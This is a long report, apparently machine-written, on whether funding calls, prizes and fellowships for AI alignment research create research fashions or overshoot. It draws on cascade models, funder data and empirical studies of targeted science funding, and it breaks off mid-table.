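# Do programs that steer alignment research create new fashions?

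## How funders steer research, and what counts as overshoot

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. A small number of funders pay for much of the work done outside AI companies. Several of them try to steer researchers toward problems they think too few people work on, by offering grants, prizes or training to those who take them up. A program like this might also draw too many researchers to one topic and leave too few for others. OpenAI's Superalignment grants, whose topics included using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, are one program that raises this concern.

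In this report, a direction is a line of research with a shared question and methods, such as interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a trained model. A steering program is a funding call, prize or fellowship through which a sponsor tries to move researchers toward a topic it names.

### Who pays

AI companies pay for alignment research from their own budgets. Outside those companies, the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Other private funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gives around $30–40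 million a year across about 100 grants, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Governments fund alignment research too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million pool to which companies, philanthropies and other governments also contribute. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the pool and said that no single organization could make advanced AI safe.

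Only part of this money steers research. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than applications. Its largest AI safety grant went to a single organization, Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Such a grant may well draw people to whatever Resolution studies, but the funder is backing a team rather than advertising a topic to anyone who might apply.

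### How a program acts on a researcher's choice

Funders steer research most explicitly through calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It starred the funder's favorite topics, marked a few others with a dagger to show that proposals on them faced a high bar, and advised applicants against the daggered topics if they had a choice. Applicants began by submitting a 300-word expression of interest. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover anything from computing credits to a new professor's laboratory.

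A call of this kind makes it easier for researchers to switch topics, since the money can cover salaries and equipment. Anyone, applicant or not, can also see from a star where a large funder expects to spend. The call can supply research problems too. Open Philanthropy published a guide alongside it with about a hundred example projects, and hoped the guide would help technical people who were just getting started. Someone could pick a project from that guide without applying for funding.

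A call for proposals can influence more researchers than it funds. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving at least 740 unfunded proposals from people who had thought about an alignment problem hard enough to write a proposal. The number of awards badly understates the program's influence if many of these applicants continued the work without a grant, but is a fair measure if they returned to what they were doing before.

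Sponsors of such calls tend to describe them as corrections. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately favors areas that the institute thinks the AI safety community underrates. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research on large populations of interacting AI agents, is meant to pay for work on problems that its sponsors don't expect market forces to solve. But sponsors' knowledge of what is neglected is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy said that its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew, and that its priorities would probably change. Some sponsors steer more lightly. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research, listed directions it found promising, and left the list incomplete on purpose.

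A prize, by contrast, pays for results, so the researcher carries the risk of finding nothing. It suits people who can spare some time or already have a half-formed answer, but it does little for someone who needs a salary to change fields. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a small example, a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that will not resist being switched off.

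Theory also gives a reason to doubt that prizes point research the right way. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, modeled firms that choose among research projects. Some firms race for easy discoveries that are not very valuable, and some take on hard ones because they can keep more of the proceeds. To correct this, a policy has to account for the inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A prize is normally based only on the winning entry and not on what the winner would otherwise have worked on, which is what anyone worried about crowding needs to know.

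Fellowships reach people earlier in their careers. At MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, a fellow joins a mentor's stream, and the mentor largely determines the topic. Fellowships can therefore steer newcomers strongly, since they have little invested elsewhere. They probably also favor directions that already have senior people to act as mentors, which is a problem if the aim is to fill gaps. One stream, described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, trains people to do the steering. Its fellows' tasks include pitching neglected work to potential grantees and writing a section of a future call.

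### Growth, bandwagons and overshoot

If a research direction grows after a program names it, that growth alone doesn't show whether the program succeeded or created a fad. It means only that there are more researchers or papers than before. People call it a success or a fad depending on their view of the program.

A bandwagon is a rapid inflow of researchers who join partly because others are joining. The sociologist Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) studies the rush in the United States to explain cancer through oncogenes, normal genes that turn into cancer genes. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987, though some of the rise may be relabeling, since 1983 was the first year the agency used the category. Fujimura explains the bandwagon mainly by a "package"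 of a theory and standardized laboratory techniques, which let scientists in many kinds of laboratory set up problems they could finish within the short time that funders allowed. Early joiners made it easier for others to follow, and by 1984, in her account, researchers were joining mainly because it was a bandwagon.

None of this settles whether cancer research put too much into oncogenes, because researchers can follow each other into a direction that needs more people. A program has overshot when the next researcher would add more value in another direction than in the one it promoted. This can be true even if the promoted direction has produced the best work in the field.

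Alignment researchers already make judgments of this kind. In a 2023 index of active safety agendas, Gavin, one of its compilers, estimated that about 80 people were working on the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a model's learned algorithms piece by piece. He guessed that about ten were working on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to defeat them. Gavin suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now", but praised it as an excellent way into the field with plenty of ready-made projects, a description close to Fujimura's package. Two years later Open Philanthropy, also without calling the existing work bad, wanted research on finding the features inside models to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool.

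Overshoot can happen without a fashion. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) modeled competition across research areas and found that it puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns. This can happen even when everyone is right about which problems are good, because a newcomer to a promising problem takes some of the reward from those already working on it and has no reason to count that loss. The model describes competitive markets, but academic credit for being first has a similar structure. Mistaken beliefs can also cause overshoot. In *Research Bubbles*, Gersbach and Komarov (2020) use the title term for research that rests on overoptimistic beliefs about its impact. In their model, the government forms its view by pooling the assessments of active researchers, who have chosen to work on that research.

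### A worked example

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two equally important directions. A direction with *n* researchers has value ln(1+*n*), so each added researcher contributes less than the one before. At first, 10 people work on the neglected direction and 90 on the other. A sponsor notices the imbalance and sets up a program to even out the numbers.

| Researchers in promoted / other direction | Total value | Added by one more in promoted | Added by one more in other |
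|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 90 | 6.91 | 0.087 | 0.011 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.86 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 80 / 20 | 7.44 | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| 90 / 10 | 6.91 | 0.011 | 0.087 |

At the start, one more person is worth about eight times as much in the neglected direction, so the sponsor is right to act. The best split is 50/50. Suppose the program aims for 50 people in the neglected direction but ends up with 80. It has overshot, since the next researcher would add almost four times as much in the other direction. Yet the field is still better off than before, at 7.44 against 6.91, and has achieved a little over half of the possible gain. The program would have done more harm than good only if it had ended up with more than 90 people in the neglected direction, leaving aside what it cost to run and what people lost by moving. Evidence that a program overshot therefore doesn't by itself show that it was a mistake.

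The example depends on its assumptions, especially that each researcher added to a direction contributes less than the one before. The first adds 0.69 and the tenth adds less than 0.10. If a direction instead needs a certain number of people before it yields much, the ranking of the splits can change.

This conclusion also depends on the two directions being equally important. If the promoted direction were nearly four times as important as the other, an 80/20 split would be about right. Much of the disagreement over whether a direction is too crowded may be disagreement over how much it matters.

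Finally, the example fixes the total at 100, so every gain for one direction is a loss for the other. If a program instead brought in 70 newcomers from outside the field, the promoted direction would have 80 people and the other would keep its 90. The next researcher would still be worth slightly more in the promoted direction, so 80 people would not be an overshoot there, though it is in the example.

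### Why share is a better measure than paper counts

If two directions are equally important and both follow this value curve, the best split is half and half whether the field has 100 researchers or 1,000. A direction's share of the field is therefore a better measure than its number of researchers, because that number also rises when the whole field grows, and alignment has grown very fast.

In one keyword count of preprints on arXiv, the main server for machine-learning papers, AI safety papers rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, nearly elevenfold. A research direction had to grow about that much to keep its share of the field. In a companion search, papers on mechanistic interpretability grew slightly more slowly than the field, from 69 to 657. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings, rose from 25 to 1,777. That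 increased their share, though much of the gain came as commercial developers made the technique standard practice.

The field-wide figure comes from a single query that joins many safety-specific phrases with "or" and counts each matching paper once, in the year it was submitted. The figure is rough because a keyword search misses work from before its authors settled on a name for it, and picks up papers that use a phrase in another sense. The searches for single directions are rougher still, and a paper can turn up in one of them without appearing in the field-wide total, so dividing a direction's count by that total gives only an approximate share. A funding call could also raise these counts without changing what anyone works on, if researchers relabel their existing work in the sponsor's vocabulary.

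*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a better-defined but narrower count. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 9 papers as safety research in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew 24-fold, more than twice the growth in the keyword count, so a direction that kept pace with the field by the keyword count fell well behind it by this one. The conference count excludes work that appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers concern AI control, a direction with dedicated organizations and funding.

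A looser definition of safety gives a different result again. *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Georgetown University data project ETO, includes research directly related to making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects. Using that definition, ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and reports growth of only 66% over the period. A research direction that grew tenfold in that time would have greatly increased its share of the field. Shares are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the field was defined, and comparisons over time need to use the same definition throughout.

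A rise in a topic's share of research can be measured well and still have an unclear cause. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a link to a known safety organization or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. The search for links missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop in the proportion of papers with links. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the organizations and funders that built the field. If a research direction grows after a sponsor names it, many of the researchers who take it up may never have had the sponsor's money.

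## The view that steering programs create fashions

People who hold this view think a funding call can start a fashion because far more researchers read it than receive money from it. A researcher can learn from a call what a respected organization believes about a problem. She can also guess that reviewers will accept work on the topic and that groups studying it will soon be hiring. Her colleagues have read the same call, and when some of them take up the topic, their choice looks like further evidence that it is worthwhile.

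### How a cascade works

Sensible people can follow one another into a mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hunch about whether it is worth adopting, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hunches. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the earlier choices, regardless of their own hunch.

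Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to enter a new research direction. The direction is equally likely to be worthwhile or not, and each researcher's hunch about it is right 70% of the time. The first researcher has nothing else to go on, so she follows her hunch. If she enters, the second researcher can tell that her hunch was favorable. He enters too if his own hunch is favorable. If it is unfavorable, the two hunches cancel out and he may as well toss a coin.

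The third researcher has watched two people enter, so she knows that the first had a favorable hunch and that the second probably did. Even if her own hunch is unfavorable, she should be 57% confident that the direction is worthwhile, so she enters. She would also have entered with a favorable hunch, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was. Thousands of people could enter because of the first two decisions, one of which may have been a coin toss.

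A cascade can also keep everyone out, if the first two researchers decline. One kind of cascade or the other starts quickly, and with hunches this good, the chance that ten researchers decide without starting one is about 0.04%. The cascade is right about 75% of the time, only a little more often than a single researcher deciding alone. If researchers could see each other's hunches as well as their choices, they would almost certainly get it right in the end.

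### Adding a funder

Now suppose a funder announces, before anyone has entered, that the direction is worthwhile, and that researchers think the funder is right about such things 85% of the time. If the funder's opinion and a researcher's hunch are independent, the simplest way to combine them is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithms of their odds. A hunch that is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.85. The funder's opinion has odds of 17 to 3, or log-odds of 1.73.

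A researcher with an unfavorable hunch subtracts 0.85 from 1.73 and gets 0.88, which corresponds to 71% confidence that the direction is worthwhile, so she enters. A researcher with a favorable hunch is 93% confident and also enters. Since both kinds of researcher do the same thing, nobody learns anything from watching them, and every later researcher makes the same calculation as the first. If the funder is wrong, about 70 of every 100 researchers have an unfavorable hunch but enter anyway.

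This calculation doesn't include the size of the grant, so a funder with the same reputation could start the same cascade by publishing a list of promising topics with no money attached. A large budget may make the list more believable, since people assume a funder wouldn't spend $10 million on something it doubted. But that affects everyone who reads the call, whether or not they get any of the money.

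The same calculation applies in reverse to topics that a funder discourages. A researcher who has a good feeling about a topic that Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger might reasonably conclude that she is probably mistaken.

Following the funder is less clearly bad for the field. The table compares how often researchers would choose correctly under different arrangements, if their hunches are independent and right 70% of the time.

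| How researchers decide | How often they are right |
|---|---|
| Each follows a private hunch | 70% |
| Each watches earlier choices, with no funder | 75% in the long run |
| All follow a funder who is right 72% of the time | 72% |
| All follow a funder who is right 85% of the time | 85% |
| Seven compare hunches and take a majority vote | 87% |
| All follow a funder they think is right 85% of the time but who is right 60% of the time | 60% |

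A funder that is right 85% of the time helps, even though everyone is wrong together in the other 15% of cases. But a funder that is only slightly better informed than the researchers does harm, because its announcement stops them from learning the little they would have learned from each other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) make this point about public announcements in general in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. As a remedy, they mention the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not copy senior ones. A funder that publishes its priorities before asking researchers for theirs uses the opposite order.

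The case in the last row of the table is more worrying, because researchers follow a funder they believe in and may have little way to check its record. Few funders of alignment research have been doing it for long, and nobody knows yet which of their favorite topics will turn out to matter. A funder may also have formed its view by asking people who already work on the topic, as the government does in Gersbach and Komarov's model of research bubbles. In that case, its announcement contains less new information than it seems to.

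The model also ignores crowding, because it treats a direction as worthwhile or not however many people enter. If everyone enters, that can be too many people even when the funder is right that the direction is worthwhile. Researchers who notice the crowding may stay away, and Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review covers the case where a long run of entrants lowers the payoff enough that the next person declines. But newcomers may keep arriving for longer than is good for the field, as they do in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model.

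### How long a cascade could last

The model also differs from real research in two ways, so cascades may not explain every research fashion. People in the model must commit fully or not at all, while a researcher can spend one day a week on a new topic and drop it if it goes badly. If people adjust their effort to fit their beliefs, others can infer some of what they think, and cascades may never form. Researchers also publish their reasons, which people in the model can't do, so others can use a skeptic's hunch if she writes a convincing critique.

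Cascades can be wrong, and are fragile, because they rest on so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A contrary study ended the fad, and a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all. In the funder example, suppose that a disappointing public result is about as reliable as a single hunch. After one such result, a doubtful researcher would be 51% confident and still just willing to enter. After two, researchers would go back to following their own hunches.

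A fashion that consisted only of a cascade should therefore collapse soon after the first poor results. But research takes time, and a researcher who has retrained, hired students and written a grant proposal can't easily change course when her beliefs change, so a short cascade could commit researchers to a topic for longer than the cascade itself lasts.

### Applicants to Swedish funding calls

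Direct evidence that funding calls influence researchers who don't win the money comes from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which funds science, engineering and medicine. The economists Mancuso and Broström studied 21 of its calls from 2011 to 2018, each on a topic the foundation had chosen, in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023). The calls drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. About seven applications failed for every one that succeeded, so what the unsuccessful applicants did next matters a great deal.

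Mancuso and Broström measured how closely each researcher's publications matched the text of the call. They scored the titles and abstracts of papers from five years before the call to five years after it, using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that groups words into topics by how they occur together. They did the same for researchers at Swedish institutions who published in the same subjects but hadn't applied.

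Applicants differ from people who don't apply, so Mancuso and Broström matched them to non-applicants with similar seniority, gender and publication records, whose papers had been about equally close to the call's topic in each of the five years before the call. They then compared how much each group changed after the call, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any constant difference between the groups. If applicants' work had moved 0.3 units closer to the topic and that of matched non-applicants 0.2, the estimated effect would be 0.1.

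Applicants moved closer to the call's topic than non-applicants did, by 0.123 of a standard deviation. Applicants who won nothing moved 0.116 more than non-applicants. Winners moved no further than losers. The estimated difference was −0.016, with a standard error of 0.03, so winning is unlikely to have had an effect as large as the one associated with applying. The results were similar when Mancuso and Broström chose non-applicants from the same journals that applicants published in. The shift was modest, but it lasted to the end of the five years.

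Mancuso and Broström checked whether winners might look less focused because they use the money to hire people who then publish on all sorts of topics. They found no significant difference in the number of papers that winners and losers published, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. They think that the losers moved because writing a proposal gave them new ideas and collaborators, and that many then found money elsewhere. By contrast, Myers found in a study of American health research that grant winners shifted more than losers for a few years.

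A rival explanation is that the applicants were already moving toward the topic. Someone who had started a project before the call appeared would have had a good reason to apply, and might well have published the work even after being turned down. In the data, she would look like someone who switched topics because of the call. This would also explain why winners and losers were similar, since neither the money nor the application would have changed what they did.

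The study's design rules out part of this. Applicants whose published work was already moving toward the topic were matched with non-applicants whose work was too, and Mancuso and Broström found no sign that the two groups' trends differed before the call. The similar trends are weaker evidence than they seem, because the non-applicants were chosen partly for having similar scores in those years. Such matching can even create a false effect. If some non-applicants matched well only because they had happened to publish a few papers near the topic, they would tend to return to their usual subjects, and applicants would seem to have moved toward the topic by comparison.

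The design can't rule out that applicants had already started unpublished work on the topic. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge this but expect it to matter less than it would in an open competition, because the foundation picked the topics and applicants couldn't propose whatever they were already doing. That is reasonable, but a call on "smart systems" or "materials for energy applications" leaves plenty of room for existing projects. In the published version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), Mancuso and Broström report the same pattern and say that they have not definitively separated the effect of a call from the selection of people who answer it.

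The study could also understate a call's effect. Non-applicants are the comparison group, so if the call also shifted the research of people who read it but never applied, the method would subtract that shift from the estimated effect. These researchers matter most to the view that calls create fashions, and the Swedish data can't show what they did. Mancuso and Broström leave open whether researchers treat calls as information about which topics are important or only about which are likely to get funding.

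The findings still suggest that a program's influence extends beyond its grantees. If even half of the measured shift is real, most of the movement toward the foundation's topics came from people it turned down. The Alignment Project rejected at least twelve proposals for each one it funded in its first round, so a similar effect there would involve many more rejected applicants than grantees.

### Reviewers, jobs and ready-made problems

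A researcher may join a popular direction without believing in it, because she needs publications and a job. As more people join, there are more reviewers who understand the work, more shared tools and more laboratories with openings, which makes the direction more rewarding for the next person. This kind of fashion becomes more stable as it grows, unlike a cascade, which stays fragile however many people join.

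The oncogene bandwagon that Fujimura studied was of this sturdier sort. The growth in oncogene projects may partly reflect relabeling, but she also reports that the National Institutes of Health increased its support for research on genetic manipulation in cancer from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Those figures cover the whole decade, so a newly created category can't explain the increase in the same way. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, a large research hospital in New York, also moved its focus from immunology to molecular biology, and its new head, a molecular biologist, replaced the old leadership with people from his own field. A young immunologist hoping to work there would have had a good reason to retrain, whatever she thought of oncogenes.

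Funders contributed through their choice of topics and also through short deadlines, which made oncogene problems attractive. Scientists told Fujimura that they couldn't expect to win further grants if they took five years to produce results. One said, "The whole structure of science is pushing for quick results."

Fujimura's account is based on interviews and observation, so she can't say how cancer research would have developed with different funding. The bandwagon also didn't begin with a call for proposals. Biologists first combined the DNA of two very different kinds of organism in 1973 and had practical methods for copying and sequencing genes by 1977, but most other laboratories couldn't use these methods until they became standardized. Her case therefore supports only part of the view. It shows how money, jobs and convenient methods can keep a fashion going, but suggests that a funder's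 enthusiasm won't start one unless there is work researchers can readily do.

David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks, philosophers at the University of Copenhagen, put more of the blame on funders. Their *Science Bubbles* (2014) compares fashions in research funding to bubbles in financial markets. Budtz Pedersen writes in *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding are leading to unsustainable science* (2014) that a bubble requires both a lot of money for a few topics and speculators, meaning researchers and laboratory managers who choose topics by following the money and the fashionable journals.

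Part of their explanation is the cascade, which Hendricks calls a "lemming effect" in *Research funding has become prone to bubble formation* (2013), a press release from his university. They also describe pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone privately doubts a research program and wrongly believes that everyone else is convinced. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two, because in a cascade, researchers who have weighed all the evidence sincerely think that the direction is probably worthwhile. If the survey found widespread private doubt instead, publishing the results might end the fashion.

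Budtz Pedersen and Hendricks's main example is neuroscience, which had recently attracted two enormous projects, the European Commission's Human Brain Project and a $1 billion American plan to map brain activity. They cite a review by Katherine Button and colleagues, which found that neuroscience studies were on average so small that they would detect a real effect only about 20% of the time. This is a serious criticism of the research but weak evidence of a bubble. Small studies are common in fields that no funder has singled out, and the studies in the review came before the big projects had produced anything. Budtz Pedersen and Hendricks call neuroscience only a potential bubble. To show that it was an actual bubble, they would need to estimate what the work was worth compared with what people expected of it, and what else the money could have bought.

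### Which work keeps its funding

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offers an explanation for fashions that doesn't depend on researchers copying each other. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob has some small but tangible results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him.

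Each funding decision is reasonable, since funders can see a researcher's results but can't easily measure whether those results make advanced AI safer. Over many such decisions, though, the field fills up with people working on whatever yields visible progress. Wentworth compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth also says that many newcomers abandon the hardest part of a problem within seconds of noticing it, before any funder could discourage them.

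Renewing grants based on early results could turn a good call for research into a narrow fashion. A sponsor might ask for work on a difficult, neglected problem, and a hundred people might respond. If only those with early results get a second grant, most of the people left after two years will be working on the easiest version of the problem. The sponsor could then point to a thriving direction, even though the part of the problem that worried it most was still nearly as neglected as before.

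Wentworth also suggests that sponsors' views are subject to selection. He describes a hypothetical head of an AI company who consults two safety experts and adopts the opinions of the one whose views are easier to reconcile with building powerful AI quickly. If something like this happens, researchers who treat a company's call as expert advice may be trusting it too much, as in the last row of the table above.

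Wentworth's argument is about how selection works, and Alice and Bob are invented. He assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong things and says he will not defend that claim in the essay. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Readers who think Bob's work on debate is valuable will see the same story as funders doing their job by moving money from a problem where nobody is making progress to one where somebody is. A researcher who can't make headway adds little to a direction, however important it is. To show that Bob's direction had overshot, Wentworth would need to show that someone like Bob could have done more good elsewhere. He thinks most newcomers couldn't have made progress on the hardest problems, which he believes require roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. If so, changing what funders reward would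 not by itself have moved Bob to more useful work, and funders would have had to recruit different people.

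## The view that targeted money moves few researchers for long

Some people have the opposite worry, that steering programs achieve too little. A researcher who reads a call for proposals may agree with the funder that a topic is important and still stay where she is, because moving would mean learning new methods, buying new equipment and giving up her lead in her own specialty. If most researchers are like her, most programs end with too few people working in the direction they promoted, and some of those people leave when the money runs out. Programs would then rarely draw too many people, and a funder that held back for fear of starting a fashion would be making a mistake.

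The evidence for this view comes from studies of targeted funding, where the funder chooses the topic. The studies mostly compare it with open funding, where applicants propose their own topics.

### What it costs to change topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of its research through open competitions, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for particular topics. NIH staff say they use these requests largely to fill gaps in what they fund. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to the requests to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change their research topics.

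Myers first supposes that scientists could change topics without difficulty or loss. If a call then offered better odds or larger grants than the open competition, scientists would apply to it until the advantage disappeared. If the advantage persists in practice, something must be keeping scientists out, and the size of the advantage indicates how large that obstacle is. He measured how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the call's text with the scientist's earlier papers, giving the most weight to rare terms that appeared in both.

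His data contain 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of them. Those whose existing work was similar to the call's topic were much more likely to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer also mattered, but similarity had three to six times as much influence in the versions of the model that measure both in standard deviations and allow for expected competition.

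Myers estimates that expected funding, which depends on both the size of a grant and the odds of winning it, must increase fourfold to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the increase as an extra $1 million a year. A standard deviation is not very far. For a group that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and next testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

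The NIH paid a far smaller premium than that. First-year awards under its calls were only about 8% larger than comparable open awards, so it is unsurprising that most winners already worked close to the topic.

The estimate may exaggerate how reluctant scientists are to move. The NIH often issues calls on topics that scientists have neglected, perhaps because the work is risky or dull. Myers can't fully separate scientists' dislike of a topic from the difficulty of switching to it. Congress also presses for research on some diseases that scientists already find promising, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

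Biomedical scientists can also move fast when they have to. Coburn interviewed 21 researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, and several mentioned colleagues whose institutions had moved them from malaria to COVID. Others changed course after a failed experiment, a chance finding or a conversation with a collaborator. Researchers who had changed direction often credited a flexible grant, which suggests that a funder can make moving easier without naming a topic.

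Even if moving researchers is expensive, it may be worth it. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, suggests that research has less impact when people leave their familiar areas. It supports an earlier recommendation by Jochen Gläser, who studies research governance, to fund people already working on a topic. A funder that did this would avoid most switching costs, but would do little directly to bring new people into a neglected direction.

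### What happens when the grant ends

A program could pay researchers enough to move and still lose them afterwards. Madsen and Nielsen (2024) looked for this among British scientists in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*. The figures here come from an earlier version of the study in Madsen's dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives* (2021), which covers 10,475 grants from two research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for biology. About 900 of the grants were for topics the councils had prioritized, and the rest were open.

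Madsen and Nielsen sorted each grantee's papers into 868 topics, based on which papers cite each other. They then compared the mix of topics before, during and after the grant using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two mixes are identical and 0 if they share no topics. A scientist who had published on one topic and then split her papers equally between it and a new one would score 0.71.

| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
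|---|---|---|
| Before and during the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before and after the grant | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Scientists with targeted grants changed topic more than other grantees during the grant, but afterwards the two groups were almost the same. The pattern held when Madsen and Nielsen matched grantees on seven characteristics, including career stage, discipline, citations and grant size. The gap in topic change was 0.084 during the grant, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 0.021 after it. Madsen and Nielsen conclude that targeted funding shifts what scientists study in the short term, but that scientists then drift back toward their old interests.

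Part of this drift comes from how the study counted papers. The "during" papers are only those that came out of the grant, while the "after" papers are the scientist's other work published after the grant ended. A single project will usually look narrow next to everything else a scientist has published, even if she hasn't changed direction. The open grantees, whom nobody had steered, also produced work more similar to their earlier work after the grant. Their similarity rose by 0.09, about half the 0.17 rise among targeted grantees. Some scientists who seem to have returned to their old topics may have been working on them all along.

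The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) avoided this problem by looking at everything the grantees published. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes* (2026) compares targeted and open programs at the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It found no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger or more abrupt shifts in topic. Scientists changed topics gradually, and by similar amounts, under both kinds of funding. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, as you would expect if scientists add the sponsor's topic to what they already do.

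In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* (2025), Brady, Traag and colleagues described the project's data, which at that point also included a Danish foundation and covered more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. But the project sorts research into over 4,000 topics, and most scientists publish too few papers for a modest shift among so many topics to stand out from chance. The news outlet Science|Business, in *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*, reported that targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI is more careful, saying that its findings don't show targeted funding to be ineffective and that programs with this label vary widely in their aims and design.

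### Programs that recruit newcomers

The evidence from American energy research is more positive. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with similar scientists. They used the text of publications to measure how close each scientist's work was to the topic of the grant. After funding, the funded scientists moved closer to the topic than the others did.

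The shift was largest under the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a part of the Department of Energy that explicitly tries to attract scientists new to clean energy. General calls from the National Science Foundation produced a smaller shift. Unlike many funders, ARPA-E also runs programs on specific topics, such as batteries for electric vehicles, and awards and manages all the grants in each program as a group, according to *Who wins ARPA-E grants* from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

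ARPA-E may have been no better than other funders at persuading researchers to change topics. A newcomer to batteries can move much further toward the subject than a chemist who has always worked on them, so a program that selects newcomers will tend to show a bigger shift. A funder trying to fill a gap still succeeds if it chooses people who have to change topics and they do, though that doesn't show whether they will stay after the grant ends.

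Students can enter a research direction without leaving another one. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, presented early results on whether energy funding increases the number of doctoral dissertations on energy technologies. Congress may spend more on a technology when it is already attracting students, so they compared what Congress gave each technology with what the Department of Energy had requested, and used only the part of the difference that they couldn't predict from the request and the political situation. The idea is that the department knows which technologies are promising, so that part is mostly political luck.

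They estimate that 1% more accumulated funding leads to 0.2–0.4% more dissertations. At that rate, doubling the funding would produce about 15–32% more, at $3–6 million for each additional dissertation. The response is modest and expensive, though the money also pays for other research. Studies that follow only established grantees would miss this effect, because a professor might return to her old topic when a grant ends while a student she trained on the funded topic keeps working on it.

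### Why the results differ

The four main studies measured different things.

| Study | Compared with | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers, US health research | Open competitions and scientists who didn't apply | Distance between a call and a scientist's past papers | One standard deviation of movement takes four times the expected funding |
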